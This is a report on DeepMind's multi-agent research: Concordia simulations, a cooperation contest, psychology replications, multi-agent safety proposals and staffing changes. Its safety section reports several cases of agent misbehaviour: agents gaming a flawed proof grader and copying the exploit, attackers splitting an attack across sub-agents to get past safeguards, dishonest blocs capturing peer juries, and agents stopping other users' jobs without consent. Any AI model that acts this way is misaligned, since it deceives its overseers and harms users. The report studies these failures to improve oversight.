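Vezhnevets and colleagues adapted a classification of role-playing gamers by the game designer Ron Edwards to describe three kinds of user:

- **Evaluationists** compare AI systems. They need standard scenarios and clear scores.
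- **Dramatists** want a good story. They might tell a villain about later events in the plot and keep the hero in the dark.
- **Simulationists** want to model real social processes, either to predict what will happen or to understand why.

One scenario can't serve all three equally well. For example, a Game Master that changes events to make a better story would make a simulation of how a real election works inaccurate.

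Researchers outside Google have used Concordia too. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), agents play government institutions such as a treasury and a parliament, and a separate language model looks for corruption in the transcripts. The Game Master had instructions not to introduce corruption, so that any misconduct would come from the agents. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announced the open-source release of a web application that lets people run Concordia without programming and includes 38 templates.

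### The contest

The largest evaluationist project so far was a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a team couldn't win by using a better one. The teams wrote the code around the model, which handled memory, calculations and prompts.

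The organisers built five kinds of scenario:

| Scenario | What the agents have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Pub Coordination | agree on a pub with friends who prefer different ones, when some pubs may be closed |
| Haggling | negotiate the price of fruit over several rounds |
| Labor Collective Action | decide whether to strike for higher pay or keep earning while others strike |
| State Formation | negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders, and keep their own villagers on side |
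| Reality Show | talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt |

As in Melting Pot, each entry played both as a resident, mostly among copies of itself, and as a visitor. Teams practised on public scenarios, but the organisers used 14 new ones for the final evaluation. An agent earned points for its own results. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent had to cooperate to do well, but included some uncooperative partners to test whether they could exploit it.

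The average score was 0.43, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports that 15 entries outperformed the organisers' best agent. But many of these leads were small, and Smith and colleagues found that only five agents did significantly better than their baseline, the "rational agent".

The top five entries and the baseline then played each other. The winner, which had come fourth in the first round, looked for common ground among the other agents while tracking its own expected profit. The runner-up built a description of the situation and of the other agents, then asked the language model for advice based on game theory. The first-round leader chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. Against the other finalists, it came last on Elo ratings, behind even the baseline, although it placed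 fourth under three voting rules. An agent's apparent skill at cooperation therefore depended heavily on its partners.

Two entries tried to take advantage of the format by looking for copies of themselves or likely allies and changing their behaviour when they found them. This could have helped in resident games, but the entries finished 20th and 23rd out of 26, counting the baseline.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to need. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower where they had to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that set the best agents apart from the baseline. These estimates are rough, because the effects of eight overlapping labels are hard to separate with only 14 scenarios. In a survey, participants complained that agents often said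 one thing and did another.

Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so the teams may have fitted their designs too closely to those scenarios. The results also come from one small model released in 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well the much stronger models of late 2026 would cooperate.

### Replaying classic psychology experiments

The contest tested how well agents cooperate, which doesn't require them to behave like people. Simulationists do need realistic behaviour. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, examined this by turning three theories of why people change their attitudes into Concordia agents:

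- Leon Festinger proposed that conflicting thoughts cause discomfort, which people relieve by changing one of them.
- Elliot Aronson argued that this happens mainly when the conflict threatens people's view of themselves as moral or competent.
- Daryl Bem thought that no discomfort was necessary, because people work out their attitudes by observing their own behaviour.

The Festinger agent, for example, lists its attitudes, beliefs and recent behaviour, checks them for contradictions and picks the most plausible way to resolve any it finds. An agent without a theory served as a comparison.

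The agents took part in simulated versions of three experiments. In the first, participants rated household goods, chose one of two to keep and rated them again. In the second, they turned pegs on a board and were then paid either $5 or $200 to tell the next participant that the task had been enjoyable. The original 1959 experiment paid $1 or $20. In the third, they expected to have to eat a dead worm, waited ten minutes, and then learned that they could measure it instead. The researchers ran each condition 50 times.

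| | People in the original study | Festinger agent | Aronson agent | Bem agent | Plain agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in rating of chosen item, hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Rise in rating of chosen item, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.5 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment of peg-turning (−5 to 5), small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment of peg-turning, large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
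| Ate the worm although they could measure it | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |

Unlike the plain agent, the agents based on the three theories all reproduced the main patterns, including the surprising result that people who were paid less said they enjoyed the task more. But Matyas and colleagues kept adjusting the agents and scenes by hand until the known effects appeared, so this wasn't a blind test.

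In the early failed simulations, some agents enjoyed peg-turning as a form of meditation. Others distrusted the companies whose products they were rating, or objected that the worm experiment violated research ethics. The researchers responded by adding memories stating that the participant found the pegs tedious, that the participant had no ethical concerns, and that $5 was a very small amount of money.

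These additions weaken the argument that modellers using Concordia don't have to specify what things are worth. Matyas and colleagues had no payoff table, but they still had to tell the agents how to value $5 before the experiment would work. They regard the need for these additions as a finding, because it reveals assumptions about mid-century participants, such as trust in the experimenter, that were unstated in the original theories.

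The paper describes the results as showing that each mechanism is sufficient to produce the effects, without claiming a precise match to human data. The main experiments can't show which theory is right, since all three agents passed, but a further test did distinguish the agents. Writing about a personal value beforehand usually makes people less likely to change their attitudes. The Aronson agent showed this effect whatever the value was, while the other two showed it only when the value was relevant to the task.

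### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

A realistic agent also has to keep track of what others know, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) tested this ability in 200 Concordia simulations. In one story, a speaker asks "Can you open the window?" and the handle is broken. If only the listener knows this, the question is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If both know it, and each knows that the other does, the speaker is probably asking whether the window can still be opened. The agent had to choose the listener's next action from four options.

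The agents often chose wrongly. They did no better when the researchers spelled out what each character believed about the other's beliefs, so missing information can't fully explain their errors. Lombardi and Lenci conclude that earlier successes on such tests may have come from patterns in the training data.

The Game Master also sometimes lost important details when it summarised each action as an event, before working out how the event affected the characters. When the same language model rated how well these effects fitted the story, the highest average was 2.11 out of 5. Two human annotators checked the ratings. The Game Master's errors are more serious than a single agent's, because every agent relies on its account of what happened. However, the study used only GPT-4o mini, a small model, in November 2024.

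In longer simulations, an agent's memory fills up, and recent trivia can crowd out the facts that define its character. In *ID-RAG* (2025), Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues gave two candidates in a simulated mayoral election a separate store of beliefs and values, which the software searched before each action. With every language model tested, these agents recalled their identities better than ordinary agents by the fourth step.

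### When to believe a simulation

In 2023, Vezhnevets and colleagues called validation the field's highest priority. One problem they raised is contamination. A language model's training data includes many papers about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its choices in that game may repeat what those papers report. Some researchers try to avoid this by presenting the same incentives in a different story. The experiments that Matyas and colleagues simulated are also famous, so contamination could affect their results too. The plain agent's failure suggests that the model wasn't just reproducing the published results, but the researchers knew those results when they tuned the other agents.

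Details that shouldn't matter can also change the results. In early versions of the worm experiment, every participant started the day in a library, which the researchers had chosen as a neutral place. Many agents took on the role of academics and questioned the study's procedures. The problem eased once each agent could start somewhere that suited its character.

A third danger is that simulated people may be too alike. A language model asked to play a member of a group may produce a stereotype, and Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that this may be worse for minorities. Agents that share one model may also agree too readily. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) audits its own simulation for this kind of false consensus and for prompts that hint at the result the researchers expect.

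The developers' proposed standards rank evidence by strength. The strongest is a prediction about real people that researchers then test with new data that influenced neither the language model nor the design of the simulation. Testing a prediction about a new policy requires trying the policy in real life or finding a natural experiment not described in the model's training data. By this standard, matching the results of experiments from the 1950s is weak evidence, and correctly predicting the results of a new experiment would be much stronger. Matyas and colleagues suggest using simulations to generate hypotheses for such studies.

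The developers also recommend these checks:

- **Fidelity to groups.** Researchers should test how well a model represents the relevant people each time they ask a new question. A model that imitates a group's voting well may imitate its shopping badly.
- **Comparison.** It is easier to show that one simulation is more trustworthy than another than to show that either is trustworthy in itself.
- **Robustness.** Researchers should vary the wording and background details, and confirm that the supposedly irrelevant ones make no difference.
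- **Simplicity.** A simulation should rest on a few general choices, because one with many special adjustments is less likely to hold up elsewhere.

None of these checks can replace a test on new data, but such a test may be unethical or impossible. Researchers must then rely on weaker evidence, such as whether prices in a simulated market move as economic theory predicts. They might also accept a looser test for people who are hard to study directly. For example, people with little trust in others often refuse to answer pollsters, but many of them write online, and a language model could have learned something about them from that writing.

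A simulation that helps researchers choose their next experiment needs less validation than one that guides a government's decisions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* requires its own simulation only to get the direction of each effect and the order of the main conditions right. Nobody has yet settled how to validate a simulation of one specific person.

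## The safety of large groups of AI agents

Concordia's agents act in a simulated world, but developers also run groups of language-model agents on real computers, where they can do real harm. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents began by cheating on a cybersecurity test and went on to hack another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the episode "a canonical event for frontier AI". In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how hackers split an attack among several sub-agents to get past the agents' safeguards. An agent that sees only one harmless-looking step has little reason to refuse it. Anderson concludes that safety in single agents often doesn't carry over to groups. Testing each agent separately could therefore miss dangers that arise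 only in the group.

### General intelligence from a network

Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind built a safety proposal around this problem in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Most safety methods are based on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will be a single system that its developer can test and correct before release. The researchers' "patchwork" hypothesis is that AGI may first appear in a network of narrower agents.

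A group of AI agents can, for example, produce a financial report that none of its members could have produced alone. One agent assigns the work. Another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent then writes the summary.

The main argument for the hypothesis is economic. The strongest model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and shared communication standards let those specialists find and hire each other. A better program for dividing up work could suddenly make the whole network much more capable. People might not recognise the result as a general intelligence, since nobody set out to build one. They could also be part of the network without knowing its purpose, for example by lending it their legal standing.

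Tomašev and colleagues also cited the uneven skills of single models as evidence. Most models at the time could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Single models have improved a great deal since, which weakens that part of the case. But the researchers note that fully general systems would need the same kind of governance if they worked together, so the safety proposals don't depend on which kind of AGI comes first. The hypothesis still has support at Google. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) also suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents.

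### Markets for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Tomašev, classifies agent economies by whether somebody designed them and how easily their effects reach the human economy. It warns that the present course leads to a vast, unplanned economy with few barriers between it and the human one. AI agents would be trading in the human economy, and a crash among them could spread to people. A designed and sealed economy would allow safer experiments.

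*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a designed market with a few guarded openings to the outside world. It has four layers of protection.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market design | shape behaviour through rules and prices | identities tied to legal owners, reputations, fees, automatic halts |
| Baseline agent safety | set a minimum standard for entry | resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown |
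| Monitoring and oversight | catch new kinds of failure | human overseers who can intervene, searches for clusters of agents that are becoming generally intelligent |
| Regulation | bring in outside authority | legal liability, insurance, international standards |

Several imperfect layers can give strong protection if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers missed 10% of dangerous events independently, all four would miss only 0.01%. If they shared a weakness, they could all miss nearly 10%. They might share one if the agents and the AI systems that judge them ran on the same model.

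Some of the rules would make agents pay for harm they cause. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes it slower and less accurate for everyone, so the market would charge agents more to add text that closely matches existing entries. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

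How well a bond deters cheating depends on how often the overseer catches offenders. Suppose an agent can gain 10 by cheating, but loses both the gain and its bond if caught. If the overseer catches half of all cheats, the agent loses on average by cheating whenever the bond is above 10. If it catches one in ten, the bond has to be above 90.

Tomašev and colleagues describe several difficulties. Human approval of every important action may be too slow for agents to stay competitive, and a capable system might manipulate the people who approve its actions. Safe agents may cost more to run, so reckless ones will undercut them unless buyers can tell them apart. Pricing programs can also learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, so an overseer who reads only message logs would miss the collusion.

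The researchers have not tested these market rules, and they recommend building and evaluating prototypes, starting with narrow uses. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarises other researchers' tests of simpler institutions. In one comparison of social dilemmas, contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation than reputation did. In a marketplace of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court with a public ledger. Agents may also avoid an institution that could punish them, as many reasoning models did in a game about contributing to a public fund. These findings are a reason for caution about designs that rely on reputation and penalties, though the tests were much simpler than a real economy.

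In June 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners offered up to $10 million for research on such questions. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) names the partners as Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org. The call has four priority areas:

- **Test environments**, such as virtual marketplaces and workflows that cross several organisations.
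- **The science of agent networks**, including how group abilities emerge and how networks become unstable.
- **Infrastructure**, meaning stress tests of the systems that handle identity, reputation and commitment.
- **Oversight and control** of agents already in use.

Applications closed on August 8, and the partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

### One hundred agents and a faulty grader

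In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five Google DeepMind colleagues published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, as tbreak reported. The researchers had wanted to see how a swarm collaborates and had not planned to test for cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

In one experiment, 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets software check each step of a proof. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library and closed that problem to everyone else. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it, but only the grader enforced the ban.

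In just under an hour, the swarm properly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a weakness in the grader that let files pass without a real proof of the original conjecture. The accepted false proofs appeared in the library, where other agents studied them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had used it to get the remaining 34 problems past the grader.

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
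| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiters | 9% | ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | refused to cheat and protested |
| Unaware | 62% | kept working and never noticed |

Only 14% of the agents cheated, but false proofs made up 48% of the accepted solutions. The rules favoured cheats, because a cheat could close a problem while an honest agent was still working on a proof. Clark (2026) reports in the AI newsletter *Import AI 472* that some honest agents turned to cheating after this had happened to them repeatedly. Others did so after they saw false proofs enter the library without any penalty and decided that the warning was a bluff.

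Nobody had told the whistleblowers to police the others. They checked the library, warned their peers, filed bug reports, proposed repairs and announced boycotts. But they could not remove a false proof, and nobody was reading the complaints channel during the run. One whistleblower guessed that the flaw was a deliberate test of the agents' honesty. If others suspected the same, the swarm may have contained more whistleblowers than it would in ordinary use.

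Paglieri and colleagues treat the library as a commons that needs the shared rule-making and graduated penalties Ostrom described. They don't think repairing the grader would be enough, because agents can search for new flaws faster and more persistently than people can fix them.

The cheating spread through the library, but honest agents also discovered it there. The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. It would not have stopped the agent that found the flaw by itself, but agents that learned the method from the library might never have cheated without it. The pattern recurred in independent runs, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but all the runs involved the same kind of race for credit.

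### Juries and expulsion

A second Google DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, tested whether agents could enforce the rules themselves. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports that the researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions, again with 100 agents and 71 conjectures. Most agents ran on newer models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon.

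Without governance, 44% to 50% of proofs were false, close to the share in the first study. In the main tests with governance, the agents retracted every false proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agents. The researchers had not specifically told the agents to watch each other. Unlike the whistleblowers in the first study, these agents could act on what they found.

The system broke down when dishonest agents worked together. A bloc of about half the agents could take over the juries and use them to expel honest members. A simple model shows why the size of the bloc matters so much. Suppose each case goes to five agents chosen at random, and the majority decides. If 14% of a large population is dishonest, dishonest agents will control about 2% of juries. They will control 16% of juries if 30% of the population is dishonest, and half if 50% is. Each honest agent they expel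 makes later juries easier to control.

Independent juries and juries of designated "police" resisted capture better. Anderson warns that copies of a model may go wrong in the same way at the same time, which makes it more plausible that half the population would offend. The juries had an unusually clear question to decide, since a mathematical proof is either valid or not. Agents judging whether a trade was negligent or a report misleading would have more room to disagree, and a dishonest bloc could more easily pass off a false verdict as an honest mistake.

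### Teams compared with single agents

Two autumn 2026 studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme offer evidence from outside Google. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in the task if missed. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program can do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, and catching the required 27 costs at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. In the other task, they had to write a news recommender that attracts many readers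 but avoids misinformation, two goals that also conflicted.

The table shows how far the average team fell below a single agent on safety, in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 59 lower | 3 lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
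| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 lower | 12 to 17 lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the model alone, or even from tests of the team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to leave a problem to somebody else. The programmers each built their own part, and the teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did and were less likely to fix it when they found that it was missing patients. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the recommender,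 where it consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. When the task was writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most other models. The study treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one, since no program could meet both goals.

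The agents in these teams shared a goal. Anthropic has observed that agents cooperate well when they can use each other like tools, but struggle with lasting peers that have their own goals. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied this harder case in *Worse Together*, comparing a coordinator, one agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The results below are for Claude Opus 5 and teams that could exchange messages.

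| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but often completed the order before the message arrived.

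Larger teams also became more passive. When the number of users sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so individual users can be harmed even when the group scores well.

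### Better models or better checks

Many of these failures have ordinary causes, and a sceptic could argue that they need ordinary repairs. A sound grader would have rejected all 34 false proofs. In the group-order setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a check that stopped an agent from completing an order until it had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 orders with this check, 73.1% met the request, compared with 45.5% when they reran them without it. Better checks may still be useful even if, as Paglieri and colleagues object, agents will keep finding new flaws and the checks will need constant repair. The juries are also a kind of check.

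Some evidence also suggests that newer models resist bad examples. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), three agents shared a software project and a message board. Two recent models, Fable and Sol, did not copy a peer that had broken a rule and gone unpunished. After seeing the unpunished peer, Fable reported the problem in all seven runs in each of two set-ups, but in only two of seven in a third. So few runs are weak evidence, and Fable often took the peer's behaviour for a trap. The test was also much smaller than the 100-agent swarm.

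Srinivasan and colleagues found that more capable models don't reliably close the gap between teams and single agents. With the shared computing budget, teams of Opus 5 agents scored more than twice as high as teams of Sonnet 5 agents, but each scored less than half as high as a coordinator using the same model.

Better organisation helped more. The Opus 5 clinic teams reached 95.3%, compared with the coordinator's 84.3%, when given clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish each booking before ending the call. The teams sharing the code queue also beat their coordinator when they had an agreed order of priority and a team lead. However, the remedy was different in each setting. Restricting checkout to a team lead, for example, barely improved group orders.

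The researchers could also impose these remedies because they controlled every agent. Agents from different companies may have no common lead or instructions, and their owners may not agree to let one coordinator act for them all. Paliskara and colleagues make the same point about systems that arise without a designer, and *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that agent economies will arise this way by default.

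## What happened to the teams after the merger

The Edmonton laboratory closed three months before the merger. In January 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced about 12,000 job cuts and the closure of the Edmonton office, and offered the researchers posts at other DeepMind sites. Snyder and Hemmadi (2023), in *Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future*, reported two explanations. A Google spokesperson said the office took more resources to run than DeepMind's others because it was the only one in a building Google didn't own. Cam Linke, head of the Alberta institute that housed the office, thought Google might have wanted to concentrate on large language models, which weren't Edmonton's speciality. Linke was guessing from outside the company, but the timing fits his explanation, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier and Google reportedly treated it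 as an emergency.

The office probably had fewer than 100 people. Sutton said all three founders would stay in Alberta. In 2021 he had described the work there as "absolutely basic, fundamental research" and said Alphabet understood how long it would take. After the closure, he returned to a plan the founders had published in 2022, which laid out five to ten years of work on the foundations of reinforcement learning. Some of the Edmonton researchers' work on games has continued outside Google. For instance, Martin Schmid co-wrote the 2026 paper on the agent that beat the best human players of Generals.io.

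### A laboratory organised around Gemini

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, explained the merger to staff in a memo that Google DeepMind (2023) published on April 20. He wanted "greater speed" and simpler decision-making. A vice-president of product joined the leadership, and a new scientific board under Koray Kavukcuoglu was to oversee research. Hassabis expected staff to have many questions about what the merger meant for their teams, but he mentioned no research group smaller than DeepMind and Google Brain in the memo.

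Smith (2023) reported in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* that by November morale was low among some of the researchers furthest from products. Sid Jayakumar, who left after seven years to found a company, said that DeepMind had hired senior people to recreate a university inside a business, and that their work was no longer the priority. A former research scientist had left partly because he couldn't tell whether his projects would survive. Smith counted 16 former employees who had started companies in the previous twelve months, up from seven the year before. Most of the people quoted had already left, so their accounts may overstate how unhappy the remaining staff were.

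Karl Tuyls was the next to leave. In early 2024, Android Central's *Two Google DeepMind scientists could be leaving to found AI startup* cited a Bloomberg report that Tuyls and a colleague, Laurent Sifre, had given notice and were talking to investors. Julien Pérolat, who had led the Stratego work, co-founded the new company, H, with them. It raised $220 million, and three months later Tuyls, Pérolat and a third founder left over "operational differences", according to Sifted's *Three cofounders leave French AI startup H* (2024). Tuyls then worked at Meta and in 2025 became chief technology officer for AI at imec, a chip research centre in Belgium.

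DeepMind had attracted academics partly because they could publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The newspaper also reported that it had become harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

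Multi-agent research has kept appearing under these rules. Google DeepMind published the 2026 study in which Gemini agents cheated on mathematical proofs, so the rules don't block all work that reflects poorly on Gemini. But published papers can't show what the company delayed or what its researchers decided not to submit.

### Departures and arrivals in 2026

David Silver, who had worked on AlphaGo and AlphaStar, left in January 2026 after several months on sabbatical (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). His new London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Silver argues that language models can't get far beyond what people already know, whereas agents that learn from their own experience can. DeepMind's results with games only partly support this. DeepNash learned Stratego without human games,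 but AlphaStar depended heavily on them.

Tim Rocktäschel, who had led the open-endedness team, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which aims to build AI that improves itself without human involvement. *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (Pratty, 2026) reported that the company had about 20 staff.

Wojciech Czarnecki seems to have left earlier than the others. The investor Headline names Czarnecki as part of the technical core "from inception" of Fundamental, a company that analyses business data. Fundamental began in October 2024, according to Daily Research News Online's *$255m Launch for Tabular Data Cruncher Fundamental* (2026), so Czarnecki had probably left DeepMind by around then. Czarnecki then moved to Silver's company in 2026 and now oversees its science team. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that Junhyuk Oh and Chris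 Apps, who had also worked on AlphaStar, joined at the same time.

Oriol Vinyals, another leader of AlphaStar, left in August with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to found Discovery Loop. Google has kept business ties with all three start-ups. Its venture arm led Recursive's funding round, it is investing in Discovery Loop, and Ineffable has a computing partnership with Google Cloud.

Google DeepMind also recruited Shimon Whiteson, who ran a reinforcement learning laboratory at Oxford, to lead a new multi-agent learning team. Rocktäschel had been a postdoctoral researcher in Whiteson's laboratory, according to TWIML's *Tim Rocktäschel*. Rora's *Fireside Chat with Shimon Whiteson*, an undated event page, says that Whiteson would build the team "from the ground up". The team would use self-play to train agents in both virtual worlds and physical bodies, so that their abilities would not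 depend on a fixed dataset.

Google's *Research Engineer, Multi Agent Learning, DeepMind* (2026), a job advert posted in June for a position in London, describes work that includes building large simulation platforms and running experiments on Google's TPU chips. Knowledge of multi-agent reinforcement learning, algorithmic game theory or computational economics is preferred, and the advert also lists experience with language models. The position is probably on Whiteson's team, although the advert doesn't name him.

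On August 5, Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to the memos in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice-president, responsible for Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu told staff the main task was to deliver the plans for Gemini, as reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

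In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three engineers said that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied this and said the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would move from Google DeepMind to the organisation that handles public policy. Some staff feared the team would become less independent. There is no sign that any multi-agent group was part of this move.

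### Which teams survived

The 2023 and 2026 announcements contain no organisation chart or budget for any research team. The best remaining evidence is authors' affiliations, job adverts and news about team leaders, and it points to a different outcome for each group.

| Group | Public evidence since the merger |
| --- | --- |
| Edmonton laboratory | closed in 2023 |
| Game Theory & Multi-Agent | leader left in 2024; some members still published together at Google DeepMind in 2026 |
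| Leibo's group | active at Google DeepMind in 2026 |
| Game-playing teams | several leaders of AlphaStar have left |
| Open-endedness | leader left to found a company; no public information about a successor |
| Experiments with human groups | Raphael Koster was still at Google DeepMind in March 2026 and writing with Leibo |
| Whiteson's team | new |

The evidence of continuity is strongest for Leibo's group. The 2026 paper on appropriateness has 13 authors, and ten of them, including Leibo, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and Koster, list Google DeepMind as an affiliation. A research engineer's home page, updated with work from 2026, also describes a group under Leibo.

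It is less clear whether Tuyls's old team still exists. The 2022 overview gave its authors' affiliation as the "Game Theory & Multi-Agent Team", while Marc Lanctot and Daniel Hennes gave only "Google DeepMind" on a paper in February 2026. Many papers leave out the team, so this doesn't show that the old one is gone. Whiteson is probably not just taking it over, since he is building a multi-agent team from nothing. The two teams could exist side by side.

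### Where the people went

Recent papers and public profiles place at least eight of the 27 authors of the 2022 overview after the merger.

| Author | Latest position found |
| --- | --- |
| Karl Tuyls | imec, from 2025 |
| Julien Pérolat | left H in August 2024 |
| Marc Lanctot, Daniel Hennes | Google DeepMind, February 2026 |
| Ian Gemp, Luke Marris, Siqi Liu | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
| Edward Hughes | Google DeepMind, 2024 |

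Six of the eight were therefore still at the company at least a year after the merger. This is a minimum count and can't give a retention rate, because the other 19 may have stayed, moved to work on Gemini or left. The sample is also skewed towards company founders, who attract news coverage, and active researchers, who publish papers. Somebody who switched to Gemini engineering might do neither. Lanctot and Hennes are the easiest to follow. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a paper on strategic reasoning in language models, also lists them in its references as co-authors of the September 2026 paper on evolved game-playing programs.

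Figures for the whole laboratory come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 technical staff at ten companies through public information. Nolan reports these results:

- In the second quarter of 2023, about twelve researchers and engineers joined Google DeepMind for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, about two did.
- It made 49% of such hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26.
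- Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

According to *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, Google told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90% of people offered AI jobs accepted them. Google's account and Zeki's can both be true. If departures stay at 100 a quarter while hiring drops from 1,200 to 200, the ratio of hires to departures falls from twelve to two. Google also compared 2026 with 2025, while Zeki's comparison goes back to 2023. With two hires for every departure, the laboratory is still growing.

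Specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of the people who left but only 15.6% of those who joined, so the laboratory was losing expertise in the field it cared about most. It gained expertise in robotics, embodied AI and machine learning for science. These figures don't fit the simple explanation that the turn to products drove out basic researchers. The published results don't include a separate figure for multi-agent research.

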